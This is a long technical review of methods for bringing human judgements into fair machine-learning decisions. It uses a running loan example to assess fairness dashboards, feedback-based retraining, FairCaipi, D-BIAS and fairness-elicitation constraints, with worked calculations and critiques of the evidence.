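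Live fairness measures show the effect of a change straight away, but people have to know what has changed. The hiring dashboard rescales four measures and combines them into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user sets. Suppose a group scores 60 and 50 on the two group measures and 95 on each of the two individual ones. With equal weights, the overall score is 75. If the user puts 40% of the weight on each individual measure and 10% on each group measure, the score rises to 87, even though the algorithm's recommendations have not changed. In the early interviews, two of five people misunderstood the score, thinking that changing the weights would change the measures, or that 77% meant that 77 people in 100 received fair treatment.

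### FairAware: spotting a bias without understanding it

Most participants who tried FairHIL called its graph intuitive, but the researchers did not test whether they had read it correctly. Verheyden and colleagues did test this with their dashboard, FairAware. It shows how fair an algorithm is when it suggests vacancies to job seekers based on their skills. Unfairness here means that some groups see fewer suggestions. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases among them, so they knew which groups the dashboard should show as disadvantaged. For example, they gave women two fewer skills on average, and did the same for candidates aged 54 or over.

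The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online. After a tutorial of about nine minutes, they spent an average of 17 minutes on three tasks. They picked an attribute and named the group that fared worst, set the weights of the four measures to match their priorities, and looked for another attribute that might explain the bias. They took the same test of understanding before and after.

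Forty-two of the 70 (60%) named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Of the 14 wrong answers, only four named the wrong group, and most of the rest were too vague to score, so the 60% may understate how many people had found the problem. But the task was fairly easy, since the home page lists the groups with the worst scores.

Time on task was the only significant predictor of success. Scores on the test of understanding did not predict it, nor did people's own sense of understanding, their workload or whether they worked in HR, although those who succeeded tended to be younger. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that organisations should allow more time, preferably over several short sessions. This is sensible advice, but the study did not assign anyone to a longer session, so the link between time and success may arise because careful people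 both take longer and answer better.

Understanding was low, with the median score rising only from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% after them. The gain was statistically significant for the whole sample and for job seekers, but not for HR employees. Some of the gain may come from practice with the questions, since everyone took the same test twice and there was no comparison group without the dashboard.

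People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the dashboard and their test scores was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their confidence was more closely related to how familiar they were with fairness measures (0.51) and with graphs (0.44), and it fell as their workload rose (−0.43). Familiarity with fairness measures had no significant relationship with the test score, so people who say they know these measures may understand the dashboard no better than anyone else.

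The causal graph showed the oddest mismatch between what people said and what they did. Seven people called it the most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task, and two others could not read it correctly. Five people found it hard to interpret but read it without a mistake. This is a good reason to be wary of FairHIL's favourable reviews, which rest on what users said about the components.

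The 43% score is only a rough measure of how well people understood what they needed to know about fairness. The researchers wrote the test themselves because no validated one existed, and 72% of the marks involved FairAware's own overall score. Nearly half the marks were for explanations in the participants' own words, which penalises people who write little. The study also used invented data, a single session and judgements without consequences, so people with a real decision to make might try harder. But even on a multiple-choice question about what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, only 43 of the 70 participants were right after using the dashboard.

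### Showing more without overloading people

To avoid overloading users, FairAware's designers showed them an overall score first, let them click through to the details, and gave each measure a one-sentence explanation. Participants still rated the mental demand at 6.2 out of 7, and 22 of the 70 described feeling overwhelmed. Fourteen people found the page for changing the weights the most helpful part, while 11 found it the least helpful, generally because they reached it before they understood the measures.

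Cutting information can make an interface easier to read, but it can also remove what people need for a sound judgement. A note on the 80% rule confused two of the five people interviewed during the design, so the designers deleted it and relied on red, orange and green backgrounds. However, users who see only a red background cannot tell that the threshold behind it is a convention. Another interviewee worried that if the screen showed only an overall score, people would never click further.

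Revealing detail in stages seems better than leaving it out. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed explanations shown either all at once or step by step. People who saw the detail step by step took in much more than those who saw summaries, with a similar mental load. Critiques from people who saw all the detail at once were not consistently better than critiques from those who saw summaries. People felt most comfortable with summaries, so a designer who goes by user satisfaction will probably show too little detail.

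For the loan screen, this suggests starting with the decision, its main reasons and one similar case, and showing the rest on request. Anything that would reverse a reader's conclusion, such as a warning about a small group or a note on whether a high number is good or bad, should always be visible. Explanations should also remain available after the tutorial, since several FairAware users went back to them repeatedly. The developer cannot rely on usage logs to identify confused users, because clicks and hovers did not correlate with understanding, and someone who keeps opening an explanation may be either curious or confused.

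### A check before the feedback counts

Verheyden and colleagues suggest building short quiz questions into the work itself, though they have not yet tested the idea. People could spot the worst-off group without understanding the measures. The questions matter more when people change a weight or choose between measures, because they then need to know what the measures mean. A lender could ask two questions just before a reviewer first does either.

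1. The model accepts 70% of group A and 45% of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.64. What does 0.64 mean?
   (a) The model accepts 64% of group B.
   (b) Group B's acceptance rate is 64% of group A's.
   (c) The model is right about 64% of group B.
   (d) I don't know.

2. You lower the weight on length of employment for the whole model. Whose decision could change?
   (a) Only the applicant on the screen.
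   (b) Only people who have just started a job.
   (c) Any applicant.
   (d) I don't know.

The right answers are (b) and (c). If the reviewer answers wrongly or chooses "I don't know", the interface should pause the change and show a short explanation that uses the figures on the reviewer's own screen. For the second question, it could preview the new weight and show the clerk's probability falling from 67% to 45%. The reviewer would then answer a new question on the same point. After a second mistake, the interface should hold back the weight change until a member of staff has gone through it with the reviewer. The reviewer could still mark the nurse's rejection as unfair and say why, because that judgement does not require knowing what a ratio or a weight is. Whether this reviewer's views should count for less when the lender combines everybody's feedback is a separate question.

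Multiple-choice questions are quick to score, but people can easily pass them by guessing or recognizing the right answer. In the test before the FairAware tasks, 40 people chose the right meaning of the impact ratio, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain it, even though the right answer was still on the page. Of the 30 who missed the multiple-choice question, 11 gave a full explanation in their own words. A lender should sometimes ask for a written answer as well, and should not exclude anyone over a single mistake. If many reviewers fail the same question, the lender should rewrite the screen.

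## Retraining a model on judgements of individual decisions

After a reviewer marks the nurse's rejection as unfair, the lender has to convert that judgement into something a learning algorithm can use. Learning algorithms take past cases with known outcomes, plus a few settings. So the lender can add the nurse's file with a new outcome, change the settings, or add invented applicants whose outcomes reflect the reviewer's judgement.

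### From a mark to a training case

Each row of the lender's training data describes a past applicant and ends with a target, the outcome the model should learn to predict (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted). The nurse has no recorded outcome, because nobody has lent her the money. The lender has only the model's prediction, which is 0. Taka and colleagues tried three ways of turning such predictions into targets.

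In the first method, the developer adds every judged file to the training data, using the model's prediction as the target if the reviewer marked it as fair and flipping it if the reviewer marked it as unfair, so the nurse enters the data as someone who repaid. The second method uses only the files marked unfair, because people may find it easier to spot a bad decision than to confirm a good one. The third uses all the marks and also passes the reviewers' feature weights to the learning algorithm. With each method, the developer then retrains the model from scratch on the old and new cases together.

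Adding confirmed decisions to the training data teaches the model its own predictions. This is useful if the reviewer examined the file carefully, but if the reviewer clicked "fair" because nothing stood out, the model's guess enters the data as if it were known to be correct. If confirmed decisions are left out, the new cases all contradict the model's predictions, and none represents the decisions that reviewers wanted to keep.

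Flipping the target can also go wrong when the judged file already has a recorded outcome, as the files in the second study by Taka and colleagues did. Suppose the model rejected someone who repaid, and a reviewer judges the rejection unfair. Her recorded target is already 1, so flipping it would teach the model that she defaulted, the reverse of what the reviewer meant. The developer should therefore set the target to the opposite of the model's decision, regardless of the recorded outcome.

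### How much one click should count

If every case counts the same, 50 judged cases will barely affect a model trained on 10,000 past cases. Taka and colleagues therefore weighted the cases so that the feedback and the original data contributed equally. In this example, each judged case would count as much as 10,000/50 = 200 original cases.

Suppose that 150 of the 10,000 past applicants resemble the nurse so closely that the model treats them alike. Sixty repaid and 90 defaulted, so the model gives each a 40% chance of repaying and rejects them. The lender adds the nurse with a flipped target and a weight of w. The model's estimate for the whole group becomes (60 + w)/(150 + w).

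| Weight of each feedback case | Share of the total weight held by 50 feedback cases | Estimated chance for applicants like the nurse | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 40% | 10,050 |
| 20 | 9% | 47% | 4,033 |
| 200 | 50% | 74% | 199 |

At a weight of 200, a single click, even one made on the wrong file, makes the model accept all 150 people in the group, although 90 of them defaulted. Its accuracy for the group falls from 60% to 40%.

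The last column of the table shows how noisy the training data have become. It gives the number of equally weighted cases that would produce equally stable averages, calculated as the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. When 50 cases together have the same weight as the other 10,000, all 10,050 are about as informative as 199 equally weighted cases.

If a participant's judgements together carry the same total weight as the original data, each judgement counts for more when there are fewer of them. One participant in the first study by Taka and colleagues judged only six files. Against 70,000 original cases, each of the six would count as much as about 11,667 originals. The researchers retrained each participant's personalised model after every new judgement, and its fairness scores jumped up and down so much that they used a running average to find a trend.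 The average smooths only the scores, so a lender that worked this way would still be deciding on applications with the latest, unsmoothed model.

Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers pooled everyone's feedback in one global model. The original model was correct for 66.6% of past applicants. Accuracy fell to 66.1% with all the marks, 65.5% with marks and feature weights, and 65.0% with only the unfair marks. The last method probably lost the most accuracy because it had no confirmed decisions to limit how much the model changed. Any correction that disagrees with the record is also likely to reduce accuracy, because accuracy here means agreement with the record.

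Instead of using equal total weight, a lender could try several values of w, choose the smallest one that changes the decisions reviewers objected to, and check how many other decisions also change. In the example, a weight of 20 seems more sensible because it gives a single objection less influence. It raises the estimate to 47%, and a second objection to a rejection like the nurse's would raise it to 53%, so two reviewers would have to object before the model started accepting such applicants.

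### Feature weights mean different things in different models

A reviewer who lowers the weight on length of employment expects it to count for less, and in logistic regression, the model behind the earlier loan prototype by Nakao and colleagues, it does. The weight is a number in the formula, and setting it to zero removes the input's effect on every applicant. But the developer has to protect the change, because if the lender refits the model on next month's data, refitting will select the weights that best predict repayment and may well restore the old one.

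Taka and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the applicant has been in the job for more than two years. The model never multiplies length of employment by a single number, so there is no such number to edit. The researchers passed the reviewers' numbers to XGBoost's "feature weights" setting, but that setting does not multiply features by the numbers it is given.

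According to the XGBoost documentation, feature weights set the probability that the program selects each input during column sampling, which makes only a random subset of the inputs available for building a tree or choosing a question. By default, all inputs are available, so the weights have no effect. A developer who passes on reviewers' weights without switching on column sampling may therefore unknowingly ignore them.

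XGBoost's *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* shows the effect in an extreme case. It uses ten columns of random numbers, weighted from 0 to 9, and considers a fifth of them at each question. The program never uses the column with weight 0 and uses the column with weight 9 most often, although no column has a real connection with the outcome.

A nonzero feature weight therefore controls how often the program may consider an input, but does not directly control how much the input matters. Suppose the program considers one input for each question, and the reviewer lowers the weight on length of employment from 0.4 to 0.1. The chance that the program never considers it in 50 questions is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Whenever the program does consider it, the tree can use it at full strength. In the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected*, a user of the software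 asks how to make sure that certain inputs always count, and learns that the setting cannot do this because the trees have no coefficients.

Feature weights in XGBoost also have no direction, so a reviewer can't use them to tell the model that a long time in one job should never count against an applicant. A separate setting, called a monotone constraint, can do this by forcing the prediction to move only one way as an input rises. For tree models, the options "ignore this input" and "this should never count against anyone" would probably represent reviewers' wishes more faithfully than a slider.

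### FairCaipi: the right decision for the wrong reason

Flipping a decision's target label doesn't let a person say that the decision was right but the reason for it was wrong. *FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a biology student whose loan application a model rejects because she is female. The bank's expert agrees with the rejection, because the student has no job and too little capital, but objects to the model's reason. The paper's algorithm adapts an earlier one, CAIPI, to handle such complaints. The developer starts with some labelled cases, a pool of unlabelled ones and one protected attribute, then repeats six steps.

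1. Train the model on the labelled cases and show the person its scores on several fairness measures.
2. Score every case in the pool and pick the one closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Ask the person for the correct outcome. If the model was wrong, add the case with the correct outcome and go to step 6.
4. If the model was right, show the explanation, which lists every input that moved the score by more than 0.005 in either direction.
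5. Ask whether the explanation is biased. If it isn't, add the case as it stands. If it is, add the case together with one or more counterexamples, which are copies with the same outcome but a different value for the protected attribute.
6. Remove the case from the pool and return to step 1.

In step 5, an explanation counts as biased if it lists group membership as one of the reasons that someone from the disadvantaged group got the unfavourable outcome, or that someone from the advantaged group got the favourable one.

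The explanations come from SHAP, a method that splits a model's score into a base value plus a contribution from each input. It estimates each contribution by averaging how much the score changes when that input is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

Suppose the model scores a woman at 0.53, where a score of 0.5 or more means a bad credit risk. The base value is 0.27. Low payments into her account add 0.16, a short time in her job adds 0.09, being female adds 0.02, and the small loan subtracts 0.01. The person confirms that she is a bad risk, so the prediction is right. But the explanation is biased, because gender's contribution is four times the bias threshold and a woman has received the unfavourable outcome. The algorithm adds her to the training data along with an otherwise identical man, also labelled a bad risk.

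After retraining, the model should rely less on gender, because the data now contain a man and a woman who differ only in gender and have the same outcome. The woman gains nothing from the correction, since she remains a bad risk, but other women may benefit and some men may lose an advantage. If gender counted in the decision to accept a man, the correction adds an accepted woman to the data.

As written, the formal test uses the size of gender's contribution but not its direction, so it would also flag a rejected woman whose gender had counted slightly in her favour.

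### What the German credit simulation tested

Heidrich and colleagues tried FairCaipi on the German Credit dataset, in which 72% of the men and 65% of the women are good credit risks. They trained a random forest (another model made of many decision trees) on 550 records, put 150 in the pool and kept 300 for testing. The algorithm ran for 100 rounds and added one counterexample for each biased explanation. It corrected the outcome in about 35 rounds and the explanation in about 30, and the remaining 35 or so needed no correction.

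The researchers compared the retrained model with a plain random forest and with reweighing, an automatic method that weights the training cases so that group and outcome are statistically independent. In this dataset, 31% of applicants are women and 70% of applicants are good credit risks, so if gender and credit risk were independent, 21.7% of applicants would be women with good credit. The actual share is 20.1%, so reweighing would give each of these women a weight of 0.217/0.201 = 1.08.

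| Gap between men and women (0 is equality) | Plain model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity difference) | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.124 |
| False positive rate | 0.262 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Average odds difference | 0.157 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Precision | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

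Reweighing closed the gap in acceptance rates, as it is designed to do, but more than doubled the equal opportunity difference. FairCaipi reduced all five gaps and had the highest accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they come from one attribute and one small test set. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, it has about 33 women who were bad risks, so changing the prediction for one of them would change the women's false positive rate by about three percentage points.

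It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting explanations. During the 100 rounds, FairCaipi also received the correct outcomes of 100 more applicants, including about 35 whom the model had misclassified, and this extra data may account for some of the improvement. The comparison did not include a version that received the same outcomes without the counterexamples, so it can't separate the two effects.

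More importantly, no person took part in the simulation. The researchers already knew the outcomes of the "unlabelled" cases, and a program applied the definition of bias in step 5. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can run without human feedback when these outcomes are known. The simulation shows that a particular rule, applied perfectly, reduced several gaps in one dataset. It provides little evidence about human judgement, because real reviewers might overlook a small contribution from gender, or object to reasons that the rule ignores, such as whether the applicant has a telephone.

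In the design that includes a human reviewer, the system warns the reviewer of possible human bias if their correction, or failure to correct, makes the fairness measures worse. This could catch carelessness or prejudice, but a reviewer with a carefully considered but different view of fairness would get the same warning. Since there is no definitive measure of fairness, it seems odd to treat disagreement with the measures as a fault in the reviewer. The researchers have not tested this part on users, and they concede that 100 rounds of questions may take people too long.

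### Correcting explanations of images

The same approach works on pictures, where the explanation is a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) used 1,830 photographs that each show one person, half labelled male and half female. Models that classify such pictures often rely on the surroundings, such as background objects.

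They tried two kinds of correction. The first, based on CAIPI, copies a photograph, inverts or changes the colours of everything except the person, and adds the copy to the training data with the same label, so that the background becomes a poor predictor of the label. The second, called "right for the right reasons", adds a penalty for each background pixel to the usual penalty for wrong answers. Each pixel's penalty is the square of the rate at which the prediction changes with that pixel. They also combined the two methods.

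| Version | Share of the heat map on the background | Accuracy | Women's share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.74 | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Distorted backgrounds, uncertain pictures, 1 copy | 0.70 | 75.4% | 52.8% |
| Distorted backgrounds, uncertain pictures, 5 copies | 0.82 | 71.2% | 48.7% |
| Distorted backgrounds, confident pictures, 5 copies | 0.58 | 66.1% | 52.0% |
| Penalty only, confident pictures | 0.67 | 71.1% | 52.6% |
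| Both methods, confident pictures, 1 copy | 0.51 | 73.3% | 52.9% |

The combined method shifted the model's focus towards the person but lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Corrections generally worked better on pictures that the model had classified correctly with high confidence than on uncertain ones. FairCaipi selects the most uncertain cases, so a lender might benefit from including some confident decisions too.

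The evidence that the corrections made the model fairer is much weaker. Satriani and colleagues point to the more even split of errors. In one version, for example, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But that version's accuracy also fell by more than eight points. On a test set of 257 pictures, errors on women rose from about 35 to 45 and errors on men from about 30 to 42. The split became more even because the model got worse for both groups, and more so for men. The most even split came from a version that relied on the background more than the uncorrected model did, so better focus and a fairer division of errors did not coincide here.

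This study also simulated its users. The photographs came with outlines of the people in them, and the study used these instead of human feedback about which areas were relevant. The outlines include clothing, so a model could still learn to classify anyone in a skirt as a woman and have a perfect heat map.

### Why correlated inputs survive, and what a causal graph adds

The clothing problem also arises in loan data. Suppose 60% of female applicants and 30% of male applicants work part-time, and the model rejects everyone who works part-time and accepts everyone else. It accepts 40% of the women and 70% of the men, which gives a demographic parity ratio of 0.57. Gender contributes nothing to these decisions, so FairCaipi would find no biased explanation and make no counterexamples.

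Counterexamples would not help much even if the algorithm made them, because they change the applicant's gender but leave the part-time job unchanged. They could also make the model rely more on part-time work, which carries some of the information that gender used to provide. Heidrich and colleagues assume that their method cannot repair this kind of indirect bias, and suggest showing people how the inputs influence one another.

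An earlier tool, *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022), does this by having the user edit a causal graph of the data. An algorithm draws the first version of the graph, and the tool uses linear equations to estimate the strength of each arrow. The user first corrects mistakes. Ghai and Mueller, for example, reversed an arrow that the algorithm had drawn from marital status to gender. The user then deletes or weakens the arrows that seem unfair, and the tool generates a new version of the dataset for training.

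The tool recalculates only the columns that an edited arrow affects, directly or indirectly. For a column y with a single cause x, the formula is

y = αβx + c + (1 − α)βr,

where β is the strength of the arrow, c is a constant and r is a random value drawn from a distribution like that of x. The user controls α, which is 1 for an untouched arrow and 0 for a deleted one. Suppose women work 32 hours a week on average and men 40, so that β is 8. If the user deletes the arrow from gender to hours, everyone's hours depend on the random value instead of their gender, and the averages become equal. If the user weakens it by 75%, α is 0.25 and the gap shrinks from eight hours to two. The tool then rescales the column so that the overall distribution of hours stays close to the original.

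Ghai and Mueller tried this on 3,000 records from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. They deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and hours, but kept the one from hours to income because they considered it fair to pay people more for longer hours. The gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes fell from 19 percentage points to 6. A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate, compared with 82% for a model trained on the original data without the gender column.

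The new incomes are invented, and 21% of women in the simulated data earn more than $50,000, compared with only 12% in the census sample. A lender that trained on such data would predict repayment as if there were less discrimination than there is, and some of its borrowers might not be able to repay. That may be a defensible policy, but the lender should choose it knowingly.

Editing the graph doesn't always remove the gap either. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the difference in false negative rates between racial groups fell from 23 percentage points to less than 1, but the difference in how often each group got the favourable outcome fell only from 12.1 points to 11.1. Ghai and Mueller suggest that gaps can remain because the data lacks a stand-in for the protected attribute, or because linear equations are too simple.

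One edit to a graph can alter thousands of records, which makes mistakes and misuse more serious. When Ghai and Mueller doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income, the share with high incomes fell to 1% among women and rose to 38% among men. The tool logs edits, so an organisation can at least find out who made them.

The fairness results also came from edits by the tool's designers. In a separate study, ten other people, mostly computer science graduate students, used the tool and all completed the five tasks. They trusted it more than an automatic alternative and felt more accountable for the result, but found it harder to use. The researchers had set the alternative's fairness scores to match the best that D-BIAS could achieve, so the comparison can't show whether people improve on automation.

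### Adding real cases where one group gets worse predictions

Sometimes a model performs badly for a group because its training data includes too few people from that group. In *An Interactive Approach to Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning*, Wang, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2021) let the user decide where to add more data. They used the same public loan records as Taka and colleagues. A model trained on only 200 of these records was about six percentage points less accurate for men than for women.

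The user first looks for inputs that are distributed differently among men and women, such as the age of the applicant's car. The program then plots the model's mistakes against these inputs, with men and women side by side. When the user clicks on an area where one group has more mistakes, the program adds 20 real applicants from that area and retrains the model. Adding these applicants quickly shrank the accuracy gap, while adding the same number of random applicants did not.

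This method needs no flipped targets or invented people, so it avoids much of the noise described above. But it requires a stock of unused records with known outcomes. The researchers had one because they set aside about 23,000 records and started with 200, whereas a real lender would normally have used all its data from the beginning. Extra cases also can't correct bias in the records themselves. And a model can be equally accurate for two groups while accepting far fewer people from one of them.

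### Choosing a method

Nobody has compared these methods on the same data with the same reviewers, so the lender has to choose based on what each one changes. If reviewers think the nurse would repay, a flipped target with a moderate weight represents their view. If they object to counting a short employment history against her at all, the lender should remove or constrain that input. If they accept a rejection but not the role gender played in it, counterexamples address the objection, provided gender itself is an input.

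Causal graphs are better suited to complaints about indirect effects, such as gender affecting rejections through part-time work. They require someone who knows how the data came about, and edits to them affect so many records that a lender should probably not leave them to one person. When the model makes more mistakes about one group, adding data is the first thing to try, because nobody has to change existing records.

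Reviewers may also complain that a similar applicant was treated better than the nurse. To turn this complaint into a flipped target, the developer has to decide which of the two decisions was wrong. The developer can avoid that choice by training the model to treat the two applicants alike.

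## Learning a fairness rule from comparisons

A developer needs a measure of similarity to train a model to treat similar applicants alike, and Dwork and colleagues left that measure for others to supply. A loan officer would struggle to put a number on how similar the nurse and the clerk are, but may find it easy to say whether the lender should treat them alike. Several research groups have therefore designed methods that learn from comparisons between two people or between two models.

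### From an answer to a constraint

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, show each stakeholder pairs of people and offer four answers: the model should treat the two the same, it should treat the first at least as well as the second, it should treat the second at least as well as the first, or it may treat them differently without limit. The researchers don't ask whether either person deserves a loan, because they see fairness as a matter of equal treatment and leave correctness to the learning algorithm.

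Each answer becomes a constraint on the model. If a stakeholder thinks the nurse should do at least as well as the clerk, her chance of acceptance must be no lower than his. "The same" becomes two constraints, one in each direction. Stakeholders may contradict one another, and sometimes the only way to meet every constraint exactly is to give everybody the same chance. The framework therefore relaxes the constraints in two ways. A slack, γ, sets how large a gap the model may leave within any pair. A budget, η, limits the average violation beyond that slack. The developer looks for the most accurate model for which

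P(accept i) − P(accept j) ≤ γ + α_ij for every ordered pair, and

(sum of w_ij × α_ij) / |A| ≤ η.

Here α_ij is the excess violation for a pair, w_ij is the share of stakeholders who want person j to do at least as well as person i, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs the stakeholders saw.

Suppose the model accepts the clerk with probability 0.7 and the nurse with probability 0.4, and two of three stakeholders think the nurse should do at least as well as the clerk. With a slack of 0.1, the excess violation is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2, and weighting it by the share of stakeholders who object gives 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.13. The average divides this by |A|, the number of ordered pairs. If the stakeholders saw only these two people, |A| is 2 and the average is 0.067. If they saw 50 pairs of people and the model satisfied all the other constraints, |A| is 100 and the average is 0.0013. A budget of 0.01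 would rule out the model in the first case and allow it in the second. An average over many pairs can hide a large violation in one of them, so a developer who cares about the worst-treated pair should rely on γ and set η to zero.

These constraints treat each probability as a chance of acceptance, which assumes that the lender decides partly by lottery. Most lenders use a fixed cut-off instead. If the constraints bring the clerk down to 0.53 and the nurse up to 0.47, the gap is within the slack, but a lender that accepts everyone above 0.5 still accepts the clerk and rejects the nurse.

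### Training under the constraints

The learning algorithm treats the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses a model, and the other sets the first player's penalty for violating each constraint. Each round has three steps.

1. The second player raises the prices of constraints that the last model violated and lowers the others.
2. The algorithm turns the prices into costs for accepting or rejecting each person in the training data.
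3. The first player trains the model with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the clerk and the nurse are among 10,000 past applicants, and the clerk repaid his loan while the nurse defaulted. A wrong decision about either adds a penalty of 1/10,000, or 0.0001. If the constraint that favours the nurse has a weight of 0.0002, the algorithm adds 0.0002 to the penalty for accepting the clerk and subtracts it from the penalty for accepting the nurse. The total penalty is now lowest if the model rejects him and accepts her. If the next model overshoots, the weight falls again. After the last round, the lender keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each decision, and this random choice creates the lottery.

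The penalty applies equally to both people, so the algorithm may close the gap by rejecting the clerk instead of accepting the nurse. A stakeholder who thinks the nurse's rejection was wrong might be dismayed to find that her answer led the algorithm to deny the clerk a loan.

Jung and colleagues proved that the game can get arbitrarily close to the most accurate model that meets the constraints, although halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the first player always finds the model with the lowest loss. In practice, they used a faster approximation, which converged within 1,000 rounds on their data.

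They also proved a generalisation guarantee. If the applicants and the pairs are both large enough random samples, the average violation among the pairs that stakeholders saw will be close to the average among all possible pairs. The required size depends on how flexible the model is, but not on the kind of rule the stakeholders have in mind. The theorem is of little use as a practical guide to sample size. For a linear model with nine inputs, its formula requires about 300 million applicants and 8 million pairs to rule out a difference of 0.2 between the two averages. Bounds of this kind are usually far too pessimistic, so a lender would have to hold back some comparisons and test the model on them to find out how well it generalises.

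### What 43 students' answers did to a model

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two in each pair should be treated equally when predicting reoffending. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record, but not whether the person had reoffended. The researchers then trained a separate model on each student's constraints, setting η to zero and varying γ.

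Without any constraints, the model was wrong about 32% of defendants. With some students' constraints, it could greatly reduce violations while making only slightly more errors. With others, accuracy fell in proportion to the reduction in violations, and full compliance raised the error rate to 50%, no better than chance.

Students who set more constraints tended to get less accurate models (a correlation of 0.69 at a slack of 0.3), but the number of constraints explains only part of the variation. Among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points. The number of pairs in which one person had reoffended and the other had not was a weaker predictor of error (0.49) than the total number of constraints. The researchers had expected these pairs to cause most of the loss in accuracy, since treating both people equally must be wrong about one of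 them.

The researchers also pooled all 1,432 constraints and varied η. With an average violation of about 25%, the model was as accurate as it had been without constraints, which they interpret to mean that a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. A limit loose enough to permit the most accurate model has no effect on it, so at that level the students' answers would have changed nothing.

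These students had no stake in the decisions, and the researchers present the study mainly as a template for work with people who do. They measured violations only on the training data. They also did not show the students the finished models, so they did not learn whether a model that was consistent with a student's 50 answers would have seemed fair to that student.

### Placing equally deserving people close together

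A developer can change the data a model learns from instead of constraining the model. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) record people's judgements in a fairness graph, which links two people if they are judged equally deserving. In their example, a recruiter knows that researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than researchers in machine learning, and so regards a programming languages candidate as equal to a more heavily cited machine learning candidate.

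The method gives each person a new, shorter list of numbers, z, and chooses these lists to minimise

(1 − γ) × (sum of W_ij |z_i − z_j|²) + γ × (sum of F_ij |z_i − z_j|²).

W_ij is high if people i and j have similar data, and F_ij is 1 if the fairness graph links them. The first term keeps people with similar data together, and the second pulls linked people together. γ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the slack in Jung's framework. A constraint prevents the trivial solution of giving everybody the same numbers. An ordinary classifier then learns from the new lists. The method also produces a formula that turns any new applicant's data into such a list, so nobody has to compare new applicants with anyone.

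Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on simulated university admissions, on COMPAS and on 1,993 American neighbourhoods, where the task was to predict which were violent. Only the neighbourhood data included human judgements, which were star ratings for safety by current and former residents. The researchers linked neighbourhoods with matching ratings, without asking anyone whether those neighbourhoods deserved the same prediction. They averaged the ratings to reduce individual bias, but acknowledge that residents may think well of the place they live in.

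On the neighbourhood data, only this method, of those compared, made linked neighbourhoods more likely to get the same prediction. With ratings for the whole training set, 68% of linked test pairs got the same prediction, and with a tenth of the ratings, 59% did. The model became somewhat worse at ranking neighbourhoods by risk and less consistent in how it treated neighbourhoods with similar data. On COMPAS, the method did about as well as the other methods on linked pairs.

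It also brought the two groups' error rates and rates of positive predictions close together on all three datasets, although the formula does not include group membership. But equalising the rates of positive predictions can force a model to make errors. In the neighbourhood data, 35% of mostly white neighbourhoods and 86% of the others are labelled violent, so if a model flags both groups equally often, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 51 percentage points. Whether equal rates are worth these errors depends on how far one trusts the crime records.

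For COMPAS, the researchers thought people could not compare defendants across racial groups without bringing in historical bias. They ranked each group separately by the commercial tool's risk scores and linked people with the same rank. In the earlier loan example, 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 50 of 100 in group B. Even with a perfect ranking, the people in places 51 to 60 would repay in group A and default in group B, yet the graph would link them as equally deserving. Linking by rank therefore builds in something close to demographic parity before any stakeholder has given an opinion. The researchers acknowledge this assumption, and a lender using the method should tell its reviewers about it.

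### An auditor who only points out violations

The methods so far collect all the comparisons before training. A lender could instead let the model make decisions and have an auditor object to unfair ones as they happen. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) considers a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot put a number on it. In each round, a few applicants arrive, the algorithm gives each a chance of acceptance, and the auditor names every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants allows. The auditor never tells the algorithm that distance or the size of the violation.

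Gillen and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn from such complaints. The number of violations above any fixed size stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds. The algorithm's total regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best fair policy, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The expected profit from an applicant has to be a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and the auditor's sense of similarity has to be a Mahalanobis distance, which is straight-line distance after stretching, shrinking or mixing the features, for example by counting income double and ignoring length of employment. Such a distance cannot represent a view such as "a short employment history matters unless the person has just qualified", unless the data already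 contain a feature for that. The auditor also has to find every violation, which means checking 45 pairs in a round of 10 applicants and 4,950 in a round of 100.

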